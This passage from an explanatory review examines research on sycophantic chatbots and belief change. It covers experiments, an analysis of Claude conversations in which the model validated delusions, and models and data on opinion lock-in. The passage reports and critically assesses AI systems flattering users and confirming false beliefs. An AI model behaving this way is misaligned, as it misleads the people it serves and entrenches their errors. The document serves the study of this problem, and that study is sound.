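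The evidence on political attitudes is less clear. Batista and Griffiths summarize a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues as showing that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann emphasize that standard models did not change attitudes to the four political issues in that experiment, while models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. The two summaries are compatible, but the second gives less reason to worry about ordinary chatbots.

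In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophancy made people more convinced that they were in the right (a regression coefficient of 1.08) and less willing to repair a conflict (−0.53). Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this research compares a sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy and has no group without an AI. The sycophantic AI may have reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict, or the other AI may have increased it. Telling which happened would require a group that used no AI.

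The experiments also had conflicting results on whether people want chatbots to agree with them more. Participants who talked to the sycophantic AI in the conflict study said they were more likely to use it again, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users want. If so, training on ratings would keep chatbots about as sycophantic as they are now.

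Neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Batista and Griffiths tested directly whether a conversation had made people harder to persuade. A direct test would have to show participants strong evidence against their view after the conversation and measure how much they changed their minds. Confidence is only a rough substitute, since someone may be confident because she has learned more and still be willing to reconsider.

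### Records of real conversations

Experiments last minutes, but people may talk to a chatbot for months. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95 percent of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

About 0.076 percent of conversations with Claude had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, ahead of invented facts. Users usually sought this validation and built on it, and the distortion often escalated over the conversation.

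This evidence describes how the chatbot behaves and suggests that stability may fail for some people. It can't show how much the chatbot changed their beliefs, because we don't know what the same people would have believed without it. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations. A user who was about to give up a delusion but kept it after Claude agreed with her might show no such sign. The classification could flag Claude's agreement, but nothing in the conversation would show that it had kept her from changing her mind.

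*The Lock-in Hypothesis* looks for narrowing across a population. In the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues model, let n be the number of users, a the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and b the weight each user gives to the AI's. The group eventually finds the truth if

n × a × b ≤ 1

Above that threshold, it becomes confident in a false belief. With a hundred users, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1. The AI in this model has no reward to maximize, so removing its incentives would not change the result. A designer would have to weaken the feedback loop instead, for example by teaching users that the AI's opinion partly reflects their own.

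Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, which repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarized the group's views. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. However, the agents received no new evidence from outside, so there was little natural belief change for the AI to prevent.

To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT hosted on another website. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

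The trend bent downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model, at all three switches the researchers could study. A further analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, run in six ways, also linked new model versions to lower diversity each time, but only two of the six results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at different tasks, which would change what people write about without changing what they believe. Even if the feedback loop caused the drops, the measure covers the topics people raise, not the positions they take or how firmly they hold them. A user could keep the same false belief all year while discussing more and more subjects.

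The method can partly detect when an expected change didn't happen, because it compares diversity after each switch with the earlier trend. If diversity had been rising and then levelled off, the trend would bend downwards even though diversity had not fallen. But the earlier trend comes from people who were already using a chatbot, so it isn't fully a natural shift.

Researchers have studied recommender feeds for longer, but Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion about echo chambers. They cite randomized trials, observational studies and simulations that found echo chambers, as well as studies with opposing results.

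A field experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds can show whether the choice of feed affects beliefs. It can also detect prevented change by comparing how many people change their minds with each feed. But a small average difference between the groups wouldn't show that feeds have little effect on beliefs, because both feeds might prevent change equally, or one might prevent some changes while causing as many others.
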